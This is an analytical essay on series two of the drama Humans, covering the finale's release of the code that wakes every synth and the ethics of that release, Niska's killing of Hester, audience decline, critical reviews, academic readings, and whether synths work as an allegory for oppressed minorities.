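In the finale Hester takes Laura hostage at the Hawkins house to force Leo to come. Laura argues for changing people's minds peacefully, and Hester asks whether violence isn't just the hard edge of change. Leo arrives able to trigger Hester's chip but tries to reason with her first. She realises he is lying and stabs him in the synthetic part of his brain. Mia then triggers the chips, knowing she has one too, and both she and Hester collapse.

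Niska reaches the house and persuades Mattie to release the completed code to the whole network, on the chance that it will restore Mia. The code restores Mia and wakes every other synth in the world. A synth clown takes off his rubber nose. Karen has asked Sam to help her die after losing Pete, but she stops when he wakes in terror and throws himself into her arms.

Ordinary synths feel nothing, so Mattie's release created hundreds of millions of people rather than freeing them, and each immediately remembered being used. This undermines the obvious argument for the release, that it ends the servitude of millions.

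There are better arguments for waking every synth at once. Under Niska's version of the code, synths would have gone on waking alone, a few at a time, among people who wanted to repair or capture them. Once every synth is awake, companies cannot quietly collect the conscious ones, and owners cannot claim not to know that their synths are conscious. The release also saves Mia, who has just given her life for her friends.

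The first objection to it is the lack of consent. Synths that weren't yet conscious couldn't give it, but Mattie could have asked the conscious ones, who had agreed in series one to make this decision together. She could also have considered Odi. He had chosen to stop being conscious, and Farnor points out that the code has presumably woken him again. Humans had no say either, although they depended on synths for food, transport and care.

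Nobody had prepared for the synths to wake. Mattie knew that Elster had good reason to make his code work slowly. Some of the other synths in factories and refineries must have had memories like Hester's. Brackley says in AMC's *HUMANS Q&A* that synths who woke wouldn't necessarily want to keep doing their jobs, and that the world economy would crash for a time.

Mattie had already woken Odi without waking other synths, so she should at least have tried to do the same for Mia. If that was possible, releasing the code to every synth was indefensible. Otherwise, she had minutes to weigh one friend against an unknown number of strangers, with Leo stabbed in the same house. Most people would probably want to save the friend, which is a good reason not to leave such a decision to one person. Even someone who wanted every synth awake should have waited until planes in the air had landed.

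Channel 4's *Humans Series Three Synopsis* reports that more than 100,000 people have died by the start of series three, and Sci-Fi Bulletin puts synth deaths at over 100 million. Den of Geek's *Humans series 3 episode 1 review* describes synth-operated planes crashing and factories burning. In VODzilla.co's *First look UK TV review*, Laura says that most of the human deaths were accidents. If she is right, the release would have been a disaster even if no synth had attacked anyone, and some warning would have saved many people.

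The release also achieves little of what its best defenders could have hoped for. Manufacturers replace the lost workers with orange-eyed synths designed never to become conscious, and the economy recovers. There are now far too many conscious synths for a company to hide, but Britain confines most of its own to guarded areas with limited supplies.

### Niska and Hester

The code revives Hester as well as Mia, and Niska promptly crushes her head against the floor. The reviewer at CultBox cheered.

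Niska asked for a trial to explain why she had killed a man, but Hester gets no such hearing. Her case would have been much weaker than Niska's, because she had killed several people who weren't attacking her, including Pete, who had come to talk. But she too acted out of fear and anger after a life of abuse, and a court could have taken that into account when deciding what to do with her.

Niska could fairly say that no court would have listened to Hester, since officials had refused to listen to her. Hester was also extremely dangerous, and if she was about to attack again, killing her may have been the only way to protect the family. Farnor's account makes the killing sound less careful, driven by a mixture of anger and affection for the people Hester had hurt. Niska probably understood Hester's anger better than anyone else in the house, but she didn't ask Hester to explain herself.

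## How audiences, critics and scholars received it

Reviewers mostly liked the second series of *Humans*, but it lost more than half its audience. Series one had been Channel 4's most popular drama since *The Camomile Lawn* in 1992. For series two, the average audience fell from 4.12 million to 1.93 million in Britain and from 1.18 million to 0.47 million in America.

In Britain, the opening episode of series two drew 3.08 million viewers, a quarter fewer than the series one average, and the audience had fallen to 1.78 million by the finale.

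Starburst, a science fiction magazine, suggested three reasons. Channel 4 had moved the series from summer to the more competitive winter season, against reality shows and costume dramas. The first series had been "science-fiction by stealth", a largely domestic story, while the second was openly science fiction, a genre the magazine thinks British viewers dislike. HBO had also launched *Westworld*, a far more expensive drama about androids becoming conscious, in October 2016.

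All three explanations are guesses, and the American figures count against the first. AMC's audience fell by 60 per cent, more than Channel 4's 53 per cent, and British reality shows can't have caused the American fall. *Westworld* didn't compete directly with *Humans* in America, because its first season finished two months before AMC began showing series two, though it may still have made *Humans* look modest. The move to open science fiction fits the loss of viewers during the run, but many dramas lose viewers as they go on.

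Channel 4 and AMC still commissioned a third series in March 2017. That series averaged 1.05 million viewers in Britain and 0.35 million in the United States, and in May 2019 Channel 4 announced that there would be no fourth. Jones (2020), in *Humans (C4 2015-2018)*, nevertheless called the programme one of the big successes of the 2010s and mentioned its BAFTA. That description fits series one best. The programme won the BAFTA, a craft award for digital creativity, before series two began.

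### What the reviewers thought

Series two has 94 per cent favourable reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, from 17 reviews, and 82 out of 100 on Metacritic, from only 8. Series one scored 89 per cent from 62 reviews and 76 out of 100 from 33. The higher scores don't show that series two was better, since critics who disliked the first series had little reason to review the second. The Rotten Tomatoes percentage also measures how many critics approved, not how much they liked the series, so series three could score 100 per cent with an average rating of 6.0 out of 10.

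Several reviewers compared the series with *Westworld*. Gizmodo recommended the two as companion pieces, saying that *Humans* told a plainer story, without the puzzles, and so had more room to work out what it would mean for a whole class of servants to become people. We Got This Covered's *Humans Season 2 Review*, written after three episodes, accepted the label "the poor man's Westworld" with regard to budget, but credited *Humans* with a restraint that *Westworld* lacked. The reviewer enjoyed a science fiction drama that spends its time on marriage counselling and redundancy rather than shootouts, but complained that the writers divert the story to raise their questions, making minor characters in government and business act implausibly, a criticism that fits the officials at Niska's hearing.

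The A.V. Club gave the series a B+ and its highest praise to Gemma Chan, Will Tudor and Sonya Cassidy, who play Mia, Odi and Hester. It thought the writers had too many ideas for eight episodes. The opening titles hint at a conflict over synth labour, for instance, but little comes of it beyond Joe's redundancy. Starburst, which liked the series even more, also found that characters disappear whenever the show turns to another plot. Both reviews were favourable, so their shared complaint is probably right. Odi's story, one of the most original in the series, suffers most from the crowding.

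The Arts Desk's reviewer was much less impressed by the opening episode. He or she found it hard to root for the synths, with their sparkling contact lenses and stiff faces, and asked how anyone could feel for characters who can't feel. The conscious synths do feel a great deal, but the review is useful as a record of how a viewer responded to them. The reviewer knew that these characters were supposed to have feelings and still couldn't respond to their faces. Neha Patel has roughly the same difficulty with Niska.

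The reviewer for Autostraddle, a website for queer women, had the opposite reaction to the same performance. She saw Niska's blankness as a wall like one a traumatised human might build after learning that showing feelings is dangerous. She compared Niska's first love to that of someone who comes out late and has to be a teenager again. She also pointed out that Niska and Astrid are the only adult couple in the series who survive and thrive, and that their trouble comes from Niska running away from her feelings, not from one of them being a synth or both being women.

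### What the scholars made of it

Most of the academic writing treats the three series as a single story. The bioethicist Mark Wicclair's *Robots as Imagined in the Television Series Humans* is an exception. It covers only series one and distinguishes the few sentient synths from the many that feel nothing. In a note, Wicclair calls the moral and legal status of sentient robots a central issue of the second season and promises another article about it. He doesn't seem to have published that article, for which Niska's hearing would have been a natural subject.

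Elrick's (2022) student-journal essay *Humanising the Inhuman* discusses all three series alongside *Ex Machina* and traces how synths go from tools to the equals of humans. One sign of this is Laura's choice of pronoun. In the first episode she calls Anita "it" while Sophie insists on "she", but Laura soon says "she" too. Elrick counts emotions, intentions and a distinct personality as human characteristics, so a machine that has them is more human by definition, but dogs also have emotions and something of a personality. Elrick also writes that Anita gains emotion as the story humanises her, though Mia had feelings all along.

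Wächter's *Mehr als nur Frühstück ans Bett* (2024), written in German, examines how all three series treat women and female machines. Its title, "More than just breakfast in bed", comes from the opening titles of series one, in which a voice-over advertises a mechanical maid. She argues that the writers start from sexist fantasies about obedient female machines to expose them. In series one, a boy at a party switches off a synth and is about to carry her upstairs when Mattie asks whether he thinks it's normal to rape an unconscious woman. When he objects that the synth isn't a real woman, Mattie asks why he wants to have sex with her, then.

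In series two, Hester and Leo hide in a shabby hotel and hear a man having sex with an ordinary synth in the next room. Hester can't see why pleasure he must know is simulated would satisfy him. Leo tells her that people can make themselves believe whatever they want. Wächter thinks the earlier scenes support a darker answer, that such men want a degree of control they could have only over someone unable to refuse. This explanation fits the boy at the party better than Leo's, because the boy has switched the synth off and she isn't even pretending to enjoy it.

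Wächter sees the three series moving from this criticism towards a politics in which a whole society takes responsibility for care. Laura begins as a mother whose family resents the time she spends away at work. At the end of series three she is under arrest for publishing government plans to exterminate the synths, and Mattie tells Sophie that their mother did the right thing.

Wächter objects that the writers claim equality for synths only because synths are like humans. V, who returns in series three, chooses Niska to lead because Niska has "humanity". Wicclair quotes a similar line from series one, where Leo pleads for Max by saying he has "more humanity than anyone". Wächter adds that nobody in the series worries about the raw materials and electricity that so many synths must consume, even though Ten, one of the first to wake, works in a mine.

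Her objection is sound about rights, but her own example from the party complicates it. Nothing suggests that the synth Mattie protects can feel as a woman does, or feel anything at all, so Mattie must be objecting to what the boy is practising.

*Humans and Non-Humans* (Villa, 2020), a doctoral thesis at the University of Milan, examines migration by comparing all three series of *Humans* with *The Aliens*, a British drama in which extraterrestrials live as an underclass. Villa calls the non-humans in both "clear symbols for migrants and ethnic minorities" and connects them with the fear of migrants around the Brexit referendum, which took place four months before series two began. She thinks television suits the subject because films tend to make androids either all good or all bad, while a long series has time for several who disagree. Series two supports her view, since its conscious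 synths Max, Hester and Niska have very different ideas about what humans deserve.

### Oppressed people or possible machines

The Arts Desk's reviewer couldn't decide whether to watch *Humans* as a forecast of automation or as a drama in which the synths resemble "any minority fighting for rights". Many viewers have preferred the second reading. A writer for the Australian website Junkee thought series one gave synths notoriously dehumanising jobs to make viewers consider their own part in slavery and exploitation.

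The science fiction novelist Peter Watts (2015), writing about series one in *“Humans”? They Weren’t Kidding*, thinks the allegory leaves nothing interesting to say about machines. The conscious synths want to live, want to be free and hate being used for sex, just as humans would. In his view, once the writers have made this choice, the only possible moral is that slavery is wrong, which the audience already knew.

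Watts would rather have seen a self-aware synth that wanted exactly what its makers built it to want. A conscious mining machine, for example, might love mining. Exploiting somebody normally means overriding what they want, so it isn't obvious that anyone could exploit such a machine, or that building it would be wrong. He recalls the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, bred to want diners to eat it. Watts notes that even Edwin Hobb only blocks disobedience in his conscious machines and never thinks of changing their desires.

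Series two comes close to Watts's question once, with Odi. If George Millican had still been alive when Odi woke, Odi might have been a conscious servant who was happy in his work, and the writers would have had to decide whether that was wrong.

The allegory does some harm that Watts doesn't mention. If synths stand for migrants, people who doubt that machines can suffer look like people who doubt that migrants can. Migrants are human, so doubting that they can suffer is bigoted or foolish, but doubts about machines may be based on the evidence. The allegory also makes Joe's complaint that a synth took his job look like a familiar prejudice, although the complaint is true, and the synth earns no wages and buys nothing in the shops. Late in series two, Joe wants to move the family to a town that bans synths. That would be segregation if synths were people, but nearly all of them aren't at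 that point in the story, so the ban is closer to a ban on cars.

There is a good reply to Watts, however. Suppose that a synth feels fear and pain exactly as a human does, and differs only in that somebody built it, out of different materials. Anyone who still thinks it is all right to own the synth must explain why those differences matter, and can't claim that it suffers less. If people denied rights to a machine that loved mining, they might be objecting to its origin or to its peculiar desires, and it would be hard to tell which. The writers avoid this ambiguity by making synths feel as humans do. Watts is right that everybody agrees about slavery, but they agree about enslaving human beings, and many people would say that it is impossible to enslave a machine.

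The reply applies only to machines that feel much as humans do. The synths also have human faces, so a viewer who sides with Mia may be responding to Gemma Chan, who plays her. The same lines might have persuaded far fewer people if they had come from a machine that didn't look human.

This reply depends on remembering that synths are machines. In an allegory about migrants, synths stand for people whom others wrongly treat as a different kind of being. But synths really are different, and the argument about them is over whether that difference matters. The more closely the writers match synths to a human minority, the less the series can explore that question.

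Series two keeps a fair amount of it, because no human minority contains anyone much like V, or like Odi, who can restore his factory settings. By series three the balance had changed. Den of Geek described the show as "two-thirds political allegory" and admired the writers for it. The critic Abigail Nussbaum was less happy in *A Political History of the Future* (Asking the Wrong Questions, 2018). She had often found *Humans* more thoughtful than *Westworld*, and liked that its characters mostly have to solve their problems by talking and that its violence is there only to horrify. But she thought series three fell back on worn-out ideas about minorities who are both despised and special. Her disappointment suggests that too much allegory can weaken the drama as well as the philosophy.

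### Renie and Sophie

The synthies are a good test of the two readings because they are people who imitate machines. Renie, a girl at Toby's school, walks stiffly in straight lines and shows hardly any emotion. A friend of Toby's, repeating what a teacher told the class, says, "We have to tolerate their lifestyle choice," and adds that otherwise it's a hate crime or something.

The A.V. Club's reviewer expected a trans allegory and warned that the writers would need to be more sensitive if they meant to pursue it. The worry was reasonable, since the talk of tolerance and hate crimes makes the comparison easy to draw. The reviewer also noticed Sophie greeting her father with "Hello, Joe", as Mia used to, and expected this to be more than a phase.

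For Renie, acting like a synth does turn out to be something like a phase. In episode 7 Sophie tells her that it is mad to want to be normal, and that synths are perfect because they don't have to feel anything. Hearing a small child say this shocks Renie into giving up the act. As a story about a trans teenager, this would be insulting, because it would mean that her identity was only a way of avoiding pain and that she needed to be talked out of it.

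The story is much better taken literally. Children grow up surrounded by calm, capable machines that never get hurt, and some start to envy the machines. Autostraddle's reviewer thought Sophie copied synths to shut down her feelings and protect herself from the chaos around her, which makes sense for a child whose parents nearly separated. The story depends on ordinary synths feeling nothing, so it wouldn't make sense if synths were simply a persecuted minority. Sophie is also sadly mistaken, because the synth whose greeting she copies was Mia, who did have feelings.

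Renie could probably have sat through Niska's tests with a still face and a level voice. But Patel would never have concluded that Renie wasn't conscious, because she would have known Renie was human.
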